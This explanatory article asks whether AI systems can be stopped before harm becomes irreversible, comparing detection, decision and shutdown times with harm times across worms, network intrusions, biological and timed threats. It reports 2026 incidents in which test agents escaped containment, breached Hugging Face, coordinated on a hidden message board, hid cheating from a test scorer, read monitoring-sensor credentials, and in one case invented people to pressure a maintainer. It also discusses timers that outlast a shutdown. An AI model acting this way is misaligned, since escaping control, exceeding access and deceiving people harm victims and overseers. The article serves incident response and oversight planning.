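# Whether an AI system could be shut down in time to prevent a catastrophe with a deadline

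## Whether a shutdown can finish before the harm does

An emergency shutdown of an AI system ends its operation, or people's access to it, to stop a harm that it is causing or may soon cause. Legislators and companies usually call the means of doing this a kill switch. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), a guide for policymakers from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, compares kill switches to the safety systems that halt a refinery or a chemical plant when conditions become hazardous. In some catastrophes, there is a point after which the harm will follow whether or not the AI is still running, so a shutdown must finish before then to prevent it.

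In a hypothetical case, a software company runs an AI system overnight on its own servers to test programs. At 02:00 the system breaks into the computers that another firm uses to send updates to its customers, including hospitals and power companies. It starts writing an update that will erase the customers' machines two days after it is sent, and it will send the update at 06:00. At 03:30 an alarm reaches the engineer on duty. She needs 75 minutes to read the logs, rule out a false alarm and get her manager's consent, and five more to shut the system down. She finishes at 04:50, with 70 minutes to spare. If the alarm had reached her at 05:00, she would have finished at 06:20, and shutting down the AI would not have recalled the update, even though the hospitals' computers would have kept working normally until it took effect two days later.

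### Models, copies and agents

An AI model is a computer program that turns inputs into outputs such as text, predictions or computer code. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) explains that most current models are neural networks, in which many small processing nodes pass information to each other. The strength of each connection between nodes is a number called a weight, and training adjusts these numbers repeatedly. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Training produces a file of weights. Anyone who has the file can copy it for almost nothing, and anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model.

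A frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its time, runs as many copies at once. Almost a billion people use general-purpose AI, according to Bengio and colleagues, and one set of chips can answer only so many requests at a time, so developers load the same weights onto many machines, often in several data centres. The largest models don't fit in the memory of a single chip, so even one copy needs several. Research inside a company can be spread out in the same way. The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new kill switch can stop ‘rogue’ AI models in 35 seconds* reports that a single research job at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, may use more than one model or more than one "inference engine", the chips and software that run a model and produce its output. Switching off one machine stops only the copy on that machine.

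Who can shut down the copies of a model depends on who holds its weights. A hosted model runs only on machines that its developer or the developer's cloud partners control. Anyone can download and run the weights of an open-weight model, and the developer cannot recall them after release.

An agent is a model connected to tools that let it act on computers or in the world as well as answer questions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes agents as making plans, carrying out multi-step tasks and delegating work to other agents, with little to no human oversight. At each step, the agent's software sends a request to a running copy of the model and receives the next action. An operator can therefore interrupt an agent either in its own software or at the model that answers its requests. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that OpenAI chose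 to interrupt agents at the model on its research computers because the code for individual research jobs is scattered and changes often, while every request for output passes through a small number of uniform paths.

### Stop time and harm time

*Halting* an AI system means ending its running computation, while *withdrawing* it means ending its users' access. A developer can withdraw a model from the public and keep running it in its own laboratory. Which measure is enough depends on where the danger comes from. Feldgoise and colleagues note that if a criminal is misusing a commercial model, the provider can block the criminal's network address or account. Stopping an agent that has left its test environment without its operator's knowledge, as happened in several incidents in 2026, may require a broader combination of measures and more organisations to carry them out.

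Two durations decide whether either measure works, and both start at the first dangerous act of the AI system. *Stop time* runs until the system can no longer act. *Harm time* runs until the *point of no return*, the moment after which stopping the AI no longer prevents the catastrophe. In the invented case harm time is four hours, from 02:00 to 06:00, and the two days before anyone sees damage do not count towards it. The shutdown succeeds if

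time to notice + time to decide + time to carry out < harm time.

Deciding to shut a system down includes gathering information. Feldgoise and colleagues list what someone has to find out before giving the order: where the incident originates, which measure would end it with the least disruption, who controls that measure and how to contact them. The measure may be controlled by a cloud company or a network operator with no other connection to the model. Afterwards, somebody has to verify that the measure worked, and stop time continues as long as any copy is still acting.

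Computer security has used an inequality of this kind since the 1990s. Schwartau (1998), in *Time-based security explained*, presented it as a way to make security measurable. He writes it as P > D + R, meaning that a barrier must hold (P) for longer than it takes to detect an attack (D) and react to it (R). In his example, robbers at a jeweller's shop are detected after one second and count on two minutes before the police arrive. A shop window that holds for more than 121 seconds defeats them, and an ordinary pane gives no protection. A defender can therefore respond sooner or make the attack take longer. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, puts much of his hope in the second approach. He proposes physical and cryptographic barriers around power supplies and autonomous machines, so that an AI that escaped control would have more obstacles to pass.

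Rearranging the inequality gives the latest time at which an alarm is still useful, which is the time of the harm minus the time needed to decide on a shutdown and carry it out. Security planners at nuclear sites calculate the same quantity for each route an intruder might take and call it the critical detection point. The engineer in the invented case needs 80 minutes after the alarm, so the alarm has to come before 04:40. A faster switch would help her very little, since switching off takes only five of those 80 minutes.

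Published figures for shutdowns often cover only one stage. In November 2026 OpenAI's *Control Room* described a central system that halts the output of research models within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. That figure leaves out the time needed to decide. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reports an OpenAI rule that responders must pause the activity after an alert unless they can identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. If both work as described, the stop comes about half an hour after the alert. Neither figure includes the time between the first dangerous act and the alert.

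### Why averages mislead

A shutdown can come too late even if stops are, on average, much faster than harms. Suppose a stop takes 4 hours on average and the point of no return comes after 12 hours on average. Both times vary from one emergency to the next, and the shutdown fails in any emergency where the stop takes longer than the harm takes to become irreversible.

Suppose that the two times are independent, so that knowing one gives no information about the other, and that both follow an exponential distribution. This is the distribution of a waiting time in which the event is equally likely to come in any coming minute, however long one has waited already. The chance that the point of no return has not yet arrived after t hours is then e^(−t/12), and the probability density of a stop finishing at exactly t hours is (1/4)e^(−t/4). Multiplying the two and adding up over all values of t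 gives

P(stop time < harm time) = (1/4) / (1/4 + 1/12) = 3/4.

Under these assumptions, a quarter of shutdown attempts fail, even though the harm takes three times as long as the shutdown on average. The harm happens within 4 hours in 28% of cases, and the shutdown takes more than 8 hours in 14%. The chance that the shutdown finishes in time in all of five such emergencies is only 24%.

If the times to stop the system and to cause the harm are both exponentially distributed, the chance of stopping it in time is the mean harm time divided by the sum of the mean harm time and the mean stop time. With a mean harm time of 12 hours, responders would need a mean stop time of about seven minutes to succeed in 99% of cases.

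Real stop and harm times need not follow this distribution, and its shape matters a great deal. The same two averages are compatible with almost any result:

| Stop time (mean 4 hours) | Harm time (mean 12 hours) | Stops that come in time |
|---|---|---|
| always 4 hours | always 12 hours | 100% |
| exponential | exponential | 75% |
| always 4 hours | 1 hour in half of cases, 23 hours in the other half | 50% |
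| always 4 hours | 1 hour in nine cases of ten, 111 hours in the tenth | 10% |

Comparing a slow shutdown with a fast harm is therefore a better test than comparing averages. OpenAI's 35-second figure is useful for this because Raj gives it as the maximum delay between the instruction and the end of output.

Independence is the more fragile assumption. It is reasonable for an accident, which can start at any time, but not for a system that chooses when to act. Suppose that harm always takes 12 hours, and that a stop takes one hour when the right people are at work, which is three quarters of the time, and 13 hours at night and on holidays. The averages are again 4 hours for a stop and 12 for harm. A stop would finish in time for 75% of accidents that start at a random moment, but never for a system that waits for a holiday.

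Gruetzemacher bases his plan for such emergencies on the same difference. In what he calls accidental loss of control, the trouble comes from how systems interact and stops when someone disconnects them from each other, so he recommends preparing automatic circuit breakers in advance. In adversarial loss of control, an AI adapts to the response and works against it, possibly by acting to keep itself running, so he recommends a planned series of increasingly severe measures. He adds that some incidents could run faster than people can decide. Deciding alone would then take longer than harm time, and only a stop that needs no human decision could satisfy the inequality.

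### An AI that is the danger and an AI that answers one

So far the AI has been the source of the danger, so the deadline depends on what it is doing. The deadline might be the moment an update goes out, stolen weights reach a stranger's computer, or a machine passes its breaking load. Successfully stopping the AI before then removes the threat. Stopping it too early loses whatever useful work it was doing, but its absence wouldn't cause a catastrophe.

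The situation is different when an AI has been deployed to handle an emergency that has its own deadline. For example, a flood crest might be due to reach a chain of dams in 30 hours, and the authorities might rush an AI system into use to plan the gate openings. If engineers find some hours later that it misreads the gauges on one river, they can withdraw it, but that will not delay the flood. The outcome then depends on the fallback, meaning the people, procedure or older system that takes over the work. If withdrawal takes one hour and the dam operators need 12 hours to make a plan by hand, the engineers have to decide by hour 17. If they withdraw the system later than that, the operators will not have a finished plan when the crest arrives.

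Withdrawing an emergency-built AI of this kind can involve two deadlines. The withdrawal has to finish before any irreversible damage the AI may be about to do itself, such as opening a gate above a town, and the fallback has to be ready before the flood. A fast withdrawal meets the first deadline, but the fallback may still miss the second. The resulting harm depends on how bad the faulty system was compared with having none. Dependence on AI can also slow the decision to shut it down. Gruetzemacher describes one form of accidental loss of control in which a society has relied on AI for so long that it can no longer collectively decide to switch it off.

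### Two opposed starting views

One common view is that people can simply switch an AI off. Axios quotes President Trump as saying that people would "always have something to stop them". In *What even is an AI kill switch?* (Hall, 2026), Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the research organisation RAND, says that a cutoff switch is probably trivial to make where a company controls the servers: "You literally unplug a cable." He thought such local measures could be enough for the incidents seen so far. Mark Nitzberg, who directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, suggested to Hall that data-centre chips could even require a message from the authorities every minute and stop working if none came.

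Others believe "there's no single plug to pull", as Axios puts it, because strong AI systems run across many computers. Vermeer himself called a global shutdown almost impossible. Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, told Hall that the metaphor of a switch oversimplifies so many interconnected technologies. *Why kill switches won’t contain AI incidents*, a TechRadar opinion piece by an executive at a software vendor, reports that the British government rejected a proposed kill-switch law, arguing that Britain cannot simply turn AI off and that blocking models at home would not prevent their development or misuse abroad.

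Others accept that the switch may work but doubt that anyone will press it in time. Ariel Parnes of the security company Mitiga told Cybernews that the hard part is knowing which agent to stop while there is still time (*CrowdStrike says it’s now able to shut down rogue AI agents*). Nitzberg's reservation was that the people in charge might have to decide before they had all the information.

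## How quickly different harms become irreversible

The time people have to decide on a shutdown depends on the kind of harm. A computer worm can reach most of its victims in minutes, an intruder in a company's network may need hours or days, and a plan that requires laboratory work can take months. In each case the deadline for the shutdown is the AI's *last necessary act*, the last thing the AI itself has to do for the catastrophe to happen. In the invented case of the software company, that act was sending the update at 06:00.

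One can find the deadline for a shutdown by going through a plan step by step and asking whether the rest would still happen if the AI stopped there. An AI can therefore bring the deadline forward without working any faster, by handing the remaining steps to a person, another program or a timer. Some harms have no such deadline. Faulty trading software, for example, loses money for as long as it runs, so stopping it late still prevents further losses.

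### Seconds to minutes: self-spreading software

A worm is a program that copies itself between computers over a network without anyone having to open a file. Slammer, also called Sapphire, is the standard example of a fast worm. It did not involve AI. It began to spread shortly before 05:30 UTC on 25 January 2003. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson et al., 2003) reconstructs its growth from traffic on several networks. In the first minute, the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds, give or take a second. Within ten minutes, the worm had infected more than 90% of the vulnerable machines on the Internet, at least 75,000 in all.

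Slammer was so fast because it fitted into a single packet, the small unit in which networks carry data. An infected machine could send out packets as fast as its connection allowed, without waiting for replies. Code Red, a worm of 2001, had to wait for an answer from each machine it tried, and its numbers doubled every 37 minutes. Growing from one machine to about 65,000 takes 16 doublings, which would take a little over two minutes at Slammer's initial rate and almost ten hours at Code Red's. Real worms slow down as they run into machines that are already infected, and Slammer also clogged the networks it used. But early on, a one-minute delay meant more than a hundred times as many infections with Slammer, and about 2% more with Code Red.

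Many sites were blocking the Slammer worm's packets within an hour, which is quick by ordinary standards. Conditions for blocking were close to ideal, because the packets were easy to recognise and used a channel that carried little other important traffic. Even so, Moore and colleagues found that the earliest blocks came long after almost all the vulnerable machines were infected, so blocking relieved network congestion but did not limit the spread. They concluded that defences against such worms have to be automatic. Princeton CITP's *Spread of the Slammer/Sapphire Worm*, a comment from the university's technology policy centre, likewise argues that only a widely used automated shutdown procedure could stop one. That procedure would have to run on the networks under attack, since stopping the machine that sent the first copy would not stop the spread.

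The Slammer worm carried no destructive instructions, but the congestion it caused led to cancelled flights and cash machine failures. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) also mentions that data-entry terminals failed at an emergency call centre in Bellevue, Washington.

If an AI released a worm like this, its last necessary act would be sending the first copy. Shutting down the AI after that wouldn't stop the worm, unless the worm relied on the AI for instructions. Nearly all of the harm time would be spent on preparation, as the AI looked for a weakness and wrote the program. That could take hours, and a shutdown during those hours would prevent the release. If somebody gave the AI a finished worm, sending it would be both the first dangerous act and the last necessary one, so a shutdown that waited for a dangerous act would come too late.

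*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a RAND exercise in which participants, including policymakers, played the US president's senior security advisers during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Many thought an effective response might be nearly impossible because the agents had already spread across so many systems by the time the players came in. This is opinion from a game rather than a measurement. The players wanted the United States to build up its defences and write a detailed response plan before any such crisis.

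### Hours to days: intrusions into networks

An intruder who wants to steal a company's files or disable a power station usually has to break into several machines first. Some of the best evidence on how well AI systems do this comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. It builds *cyber ranges*, simulated networks that a model can attack without harming anyone. One of these, The Last Ones, imitates a corporate network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it.

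AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports the first complete attack, in April 2026. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview finished three of its ten runs and completed 22 steps on average. In May, a newer version finished six of ten and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished three of ten, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026). The newer Mythos Preview was also the first model to solve Cooling Tower, a range that includes the kind of system that controls industrial equipment, and finished three of ten runs on it.

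Other models soon gained the ability. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that by August four hosted models had solved The Last Ones, the best of them in seven of ten runs. (CAISI is AISI's American counterpart.) Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 solved it once in ten attempts, and Moonshot had announced that it would publish the model's weights.

None of these results gives a harm time. The 20 hours are an estimate of human working time, and AISI's posts on The Last Ones report how many steps the models took and how much text they processed, but not how long they ran. AISI's best-known trend is also based on human working time. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber task a model can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would take, had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. The trend shows that models can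 carry out longer attacks unaided, but a task that takes an expert ten hours might take a model one hour or thirty.

Clock times are available for a harder range, Zero Energy, which has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke in on every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives median times of 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra and 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra. The typical cost fell from $429 to $168.

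The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) gives a different figure for GPT-6.2 Astra, just over five hours, which could be the fastest run, though the article doesn't specify. The difference matters for planning a shutdown because about half of runs finish before the median. Suppose an attack begins at midnight and nobody can stop it until staff arrive at eight. They would have plenty of time to stop an attack that takes 15.4 hours, but would arrive almost three hours too late for one that takes just over five.

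Attacks on real networks could be slower or faster than this. Zero Energy had automated protection on its machines but no security staff to respond, and AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. A mistake in the network's set-up also let the models skip a stage they were meant to complete. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre pointed out that the results are not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team, as Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* (2026) reports. But he also thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones, and AISI describes its findings as a minimum estimate of what the models can do.

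Reports of real attacks suggest that some AI-assisted attacks are faster than attacks by people alone. *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack*, by Unit 42, which investigates incidents for the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a ransomware case in which a human attacker used AI agents to break into a company's network. The intrusion took under ten hours, according to SC Media's *Human attacker uses AI agents to breach enterprise network*, and Unit 42 thinks the same work would take people about two weeks. Some of what is known about the AI's role comes from the attacker, who described it while negotiating with the investigators. Security Magazine reports another AI-assisted attack that took less than an hour from start to finish. These are single cases from companies that sell security services, so they show that such speeds are possible but not how common they are.

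After breaking into a network, an intruder must still take further steps to cause a catastrophe, and the last step depends on the intruder's goal. In a theft, it is sending out the last piece of data the thief needs. A halt partway through may leave the thief with an unusable fragment, which matters most for very large files such as a model's weights. In sabotage, the last step is giving the destructive command or installing a program that will give it later. If the halt comes before then, the owners must still clean up a compromised network, but they avoid the disaster.

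An agent can also leave things behind that remain dangerous after it stops. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 19 unauthorised actions that agents took against real people and organisations between 25 and 28 July, during a test in which AISI had given them open internet access. In the most serious case, an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 proposed a malicious change to a public software project, then invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. AISI ended all the runs within an hour of the alert on 28 July, but the agents' material stayed on GitHub, the site where the project keeps its code, until AISI and GitHub removed it. During the test, later agents had found and used accounts and files that an earlier agent had left for them.

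The maintainer refused the change, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. But an undecided maintainer could have accepted the change after the agents stopped. In that case, the AI's last necessary act would have been its final message to the maintainer.

Publishing a model's weights cannot be reversed, which also limits what withdrawing a hosted model can achieve. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) reports that the best open-weight models it covers were four to seven months behind the leading hosted models in cyber ability. If that gap holds, withdrawing a hosted model to stop criminals from using it gains a few months, after which they may be able to download an equally capable one.

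### Weeks to months: harms that pass through people, laboratories and factories

Some plans include work that software cannot do by itself, such as growing a microbe or machining a metal part. An AI can advise the people who do the work, or place an order with a company, but the physical steps still take time. The AI may therefore finish its part well before the damage occurs.

Suppose a group wants to make and release a dangerous pathogen. The project takes 12 weeks, and the group needs an AI's advice during the first five. If the developer withdraws the AI in week four, the group may be left with a problem it cannot solve. Withdrawing it in week six has no effect, because the group already has all the advice it needs. Harm time is therefore five weeks, even though the release comes seven weeks later and the first patients fall ill later still. During those seven weeks, the police or a suspicious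 supplier can still stop the group.

After its release, a contagious disease spreads from person to person without the AI's involvement. If each patient infects two others on average, every original case leads to about 1,000 new cases in the tenth round of infection and about a million in the twentieth. Isolation, treatment and vaccines can bring the average below one, and the outbreak then dies out. But people usually fall ill some days after infection, so several rounds may pass before doctors notice. Anthrax rarely passes between people, so an anthrax attack would not grow this way, but halting an AI wouldn't help those who had already inhaled it.

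How much an AI would speed up such a project is far less certain than how fast it can attack a network. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons. These precautions are not evidence that the models do help. A novice who knows the steps of a procedure may still lack the materials or skill to carry it out, and the report adds that it is hard to judge how much practical obstacles still hold such people back.

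AISI announced two studies of specialised biological software in October 2026. One tested whether AI coding agents can rebuild published biological AI tools from limited information, which matters because some developers try to control who can use such tools. The other looked at open-weight protein models and found that filtering the training data was an effective safeguard, though further training might undo it. These studies are about access to the tools and didn't measure how much sooner someone with an AI would finish the laboratory work, so they can't be used to check the five weeks in the example above.

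Harm can also continue after a shutdown if the AI has already sent a design to a factory. For example, an AI might design a valve for hospital ventilators that has a dangerous flaw, and send the design to a manufacturer. The manufacturer could then produce faulty valves for months, even if the AI is shut down. There is more time to intervene than with a worm, because an engineer can still reject the design and a hospital can still refuse the delivery, but they have to know that something is wrong. Whoever shuts down the AI therefore also needs to find out what it has already sent, and to whom.

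### Fixed dates

An AI can schedule an action for a later date. The last thing it needs to do is set the timer, which may take minutes even if the date is months away. An ordinary computer clock can then trigger the action even if the AI has been switched off. After the timer is set, the remaining months are useful only for finding and removing the timers, but somebody who discovers the date in the AI's records might think it is the deadline for switching off the AI.

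Moore and colleagues pointed out that a more sophisticated version of the Slammer worm might have stopped sending packets once it had infected every vulnerable machine, then lain dormant on more than 75,000 of them to do harm later. They thought that just identifying such an attack would probably have taken hours or days, and that investigators might never have found many of the infected machines.

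The effect of halting the AI depends on how the timer works. If the timer only wakes the AI, which then has to carry out the attack itself, halting the AI at any time before the date prevents the harm. If the timer sets off the attack when it stops receiving a regular signal from the AI, halting the AI would cause the harm, so responders have to disarm the timer first.

A known deadline can also come from a threat that the AI did not create. For example, many older computers store the time as a count of seconds since 1970, in a format that cannot count past 19 January 2038. Shutting down an AI that repairs these computers will not postpone that date.

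Suppose an AI has repaired 600 of 1,000 hospital systems when its owners discover that it has also been copying patients' records. Their technicians can repair five systems a day by hand, so the remaining 400 will take 80 days. If the owners withdraw the AI at least 80 days before the deadline, the hospitals lose only money. If they withdraw it 30 days before, 250 systems will still be unrepaired at the deadline. The owners might reasonably keep the AI running for a while under close watch, which would make no sense if the AI were the only danger.

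### Harm times compared

The intrusion times in the table come from AISI's Zero Energy range and the two reported attacks. The laboratory and factory times are rough guesses at how long the AI's part might last, because nobody has measured them in the same way.

| Threat | Harm time | Last necessary act of the AI | Does a halt after that act still help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-spreading software | The time the AI needs to prepare it; seconds or less if the software is ready. The spread itself can take minutes. | Sending the first copy | No, unless the software needs further instructions from the AI |
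| Theft of data or model weights | Under an hour to about two days | Sending out the last piece the thief needs | Not for what has left; it can prevent further theft |
| Sabotage through a network | Under an hour to about two days to gain control, plus the time to prepare the damage | Giving the destructive command or installing a program that will give it | No, though the owners may find and remove a program that has not yet acted |
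| Biological release | Possibly weeks to months | Giving the last advice that the people involved need | No; before the release, others can still stop those people |
| Dangerous factory product | Possibly days to weeks, with damage months later | Sending the design or placing the order | No; the factory or its customers can still cancel |
| Action scheduled for a later date | Possibly minutes, whatever the date | Setting the timer | Only if the action still needs the AI; it does harm if the timer reacts to the AI's silence |
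| Outside threat with a known date | The date is independent of the AI | None, since the AI is not the cause | It cannot delay the threat, and it makes matters worse if no fallback is ready |

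## How long it takes to notice the danger and decide to stop

Outsiders rarely learn how long a company took to notice that its AI system had become dangerous, but an incident in July 2026 is an exception. AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into the computers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Both companies have published accounts, and OpenAI's technical report gives the times of many events to the minute.

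The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find weaknesses in software and use them to break in. OpenAI runs such tests without some of its usual safeguards so that the results reflect what a model can do, and it had tried to keep these agents off the internet. An unreleased research model drove most of the attack, and GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the episode. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the two organisations identified 1,200 agents that had exchanged messages on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

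### Warnings before the breach

OpenAI had signs of trouble more than six weeks before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board that the agents had set up inside a company store of software packages. The team also saw agents reaching the internet when they were not supposed to. But the leaders who handled a related incident in early July did not know about the message board or understand its importance, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

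On 26 June, agents gained administrator control of the package store. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, and responders traced the activity to ExploitGym. They also worked out that agents were using the store to exchange messages and move through the network. Fourteen days before the breach of Hugging Face, the staff on call nevertheless advised that there was no need to stop the test.

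Late on 4 July, the agents' heavy use of the store made it crash. Responders investigating the crash on 5 July found that someone had taken control of the store. OpenAI then took it offline, almost nine days after the agents had gained control. OpenAI rebuilt the store, fixed the weakness it had found and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. At 00:06 on 8 July (all times are in UTC), an agent reached the internet again.

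OpenAI's technical report of 26 August says that some of these early signs "could have" led to an earlier response, while the post published with it says "should have". "Should have" seems fairer for 27 June, because the monitoring tool had worked, the responders had correctly identified the source, and all that remained was for OpenAI to decide to stop.

### From the escape to the last copy

The agents got into Hugging Face after three and a half days on the internet. On 10 July they found 14 working access tokens, which work like passwords, that Hugging Face users had accidentally made public. Early on 11 July they obtained secret credentials from one of Hugging Face's machines, and at 16:07 they ran their first command on one of these machines. In under 13 hours they went from controlling part of a single machine to having administrator-level access across several clusters (groups of machines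 managed together). They copied some of Hugging Face's private source code shortly before 01:00 on 13 July.

The last action Hugging Face could recover took place at 14:14 on 13 July. By 16 July it had removed the agents from its machines, but they were still running at OpenAI. Between 13 and 19 July they turned back to OpenAI's network, and OpenAI's monitoring tool flagged unusual activity there at 12:03 on 19 July.

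OpenAI's responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37 the same day, and by 20 July they had blocked anyone from starting new ones. On 20 July OpenAI also recognised that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. It took nine more days to stop every relevant version of the research model.

| From | To | Time between them |
|---|---|---|
| Agents reach the internet (8 July, 00:06) | First command on a Hugging Face machine (11 July, 16:07) | 3 days 16 hours |
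| First command on a Hugging Face machine | Last action Hugging Face recovered (13 July, 14:14) | 1 day 22 hours |
| Agents reach the internet | OpenAI's alert (19 July, 12:03) | 11 days 12 hours |
| OpenAI's alert | OpenAI begins stopping the tests (19 July, 17:37) | 5 hours 34 minutes |
| OpenAI's alert | OpenAI recognises the link to Hugging Face (20 July) | 12 to 36 hours |
| OpenAI's alert | Staff report the model family shut down (by 23 July) | about 4 days |
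| OpenAI's alert | All training and use of the main research model ends (25 July) | about 6 days |
| OpenAI's alert | OpenAI finds and shuts down an overlooked checkpoint (29 July) | about 10 days |

A checkpoint is a saved version of a model from some point in its training. The checkpoint that OpenAI found on 29 July had been receiving little traffic and belonged to the family that staff had reported shut down on 23 July. OpenAI doesn't explain in its report why the main model's training and use ended only on 25 July if all the family's workloads had stopped by 23 July. Stop time was about three weeks from the first internet access on 8 July if this last checkpoint is included.

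Stop time was 11 days and 17.5 hours, counting only to the moment when OpenAI began stopping the tests, and 98% of it passed before the alert. Harm time was much shorter. Hugging Face's secret credentials were on the agents' message board 77 hours after the agents reached the internet, and OpenAI began its shutdown more than six and a half days after the source code was stolen. If either theft had been the last step towards a catastrophe, a faster off switch would not have prevented it.

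The agents also gained more access during the five and a half hours after the alert. At 14:43, they used stolen credentials to read 956 of OpenAI's stored secrets, including credentials for sensors belonging to the monitoring tool that had raised the alert. Just over an hour later, they gained full control of the machine running one of their test environments. OpenAI doesn't report that the agents used the sensor credentials to interfere with the tool, but a system trying to avoid a shutdown might have done so while the responders were still investigating.

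These agents were not especially hard to catch. They tried to hide their cheating from the program that scored the test, but OpenAI found little evidence that they tried to deceive human reviewers, and they often said explicitly in their written reasoning what they were doing. People could take longer to notice the danger if an AI hid its actions from them.

### What Hugging Face knew

Hugging Face noticed the attack sooner than OpenAI did, but could not shut down the AI. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday 16 July, dates the detection to "earlier this week" and gives no hour. If staff noticed the attack on Monday 13 July, they did so roughly two days after the first command on their machines. They could close the weakness, replace stolen credentials and rebuild the affected machines, but they did not know which model was behind the attack or who was running it.

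OpenAI could stop the agents but did not know what they had done. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. By the time OpenAI realised that its models were responsible, Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI, according to The Decoder. The two companies connected the breach to OpenAI's models only on 20 July, when OpenAI asked for help cancelling Hugging Face credentials it had found in its internal investigation. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) describes how OpenAI learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them because of the attack. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server in its records. If it could have traced that name to a responsible person at OpenAI on 13 July, the agents might have had most of a week less to act.

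AI both helped and delayed Hugging Face's investigation. An AI system that sorts security warnings had flagged the intrusion. Staff then tried to use leading commercial models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model it could run on its own machines, and finished the analysis in hours, rather than the days it thought such work would usually take. The company recommends that others choose and test such a model before an emergency.

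The published accounts disagree on several dates:

- OpenAI starts the incident with the internet access at 00:06 on 8 July. Hugging Face's later reconstruction, which Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes, begins at 02:28 on 9 July. Hugging Face was working from the records of an outside machine that the agents had used, so it may not have seen their earlier activity inside OpenAI.
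- Fortune (2026) dates the attack from 9 to 13 July on the basis of Hugging Face's account, while The Decoder writes of two and a half days. The shorter figure roughly matches the time between the first leak from Hugging Face's own machines and the last recovered action.
- Willison, working from a talk that OpenAI gave in August, puts OpenAI's first contact with Hugging Face on 16 July. The later technical report puts it on 17 July.

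These differences don't change the main result, because OpenAI's alert came at least ten days after the agents' activity began, whichever of these dates is correct.

Many of the important moments fell on weekends. Staff decided on a Saturday not to stop the test, the agents entered Hugging Face on another Saturday, and OpenAI's alert came on Sunday 19 July. Neither company's account suggests that the agents chose these days. Hugging Face has since changed its alarms so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

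### Other incidents in 2026

Other organisations also lost control of AI agents during tests in 2026. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that in the weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic and Meta both said their models had hacked real systems. According to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), Anthropic made its announcement on 30 July, and the earliest of the tests took place in April. In September, an agent in an OpenAI training run got past a network filter and sent questions to an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

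| Incident | Start | Discovery | Stop | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents take over the package store | 26 June | Alert on 27 June; takeover found on 5 July | Store taken offline on 5 July | 5 August |
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | 8 July | Hugging Face: by 16 July; OpenAI: alert on 19 July, link found on 20 July | Hugging Face: agents removed by 16 July, exact date unknown; OpenAI: tests and models stopped from 19 to 29 July | Hugging Face: 16 July; OpenAI: 21 July |
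| Agents act without permission in a test by the UK AI Security Institute | 25 July | 28 July | 28 July, within an hour of the alert | Later in 2026 |
| Anthropic models breach three organisations | April at the earliest | Unknown | Unknown | 30 July |
| OpenAI agent gets past a network filter | 20 September | Unknown | Unknown | By 25 September |

A company may discover an incident long before announcing it, so the dates for Anthropic do not mean that it took more than three months to notice. OpenAI, for example, found the takeover of its package store on 5 July and described it publicly a month later. Anthropic's announcement also would not show when the models stopped, since the tests may have ended long before anyone examined the test records.

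Staff in the British test, like those at OpenAI, took days to notice, but they ended every run within an hour of getting an alert. OpenAI took five and a half hours to begin stopping its runs. The British institute was running its own test and could end all of it at once, whereas OpenAI's responders first had to trace an alert about internal credentials to a particular set of tests.

### The 30-minute rule

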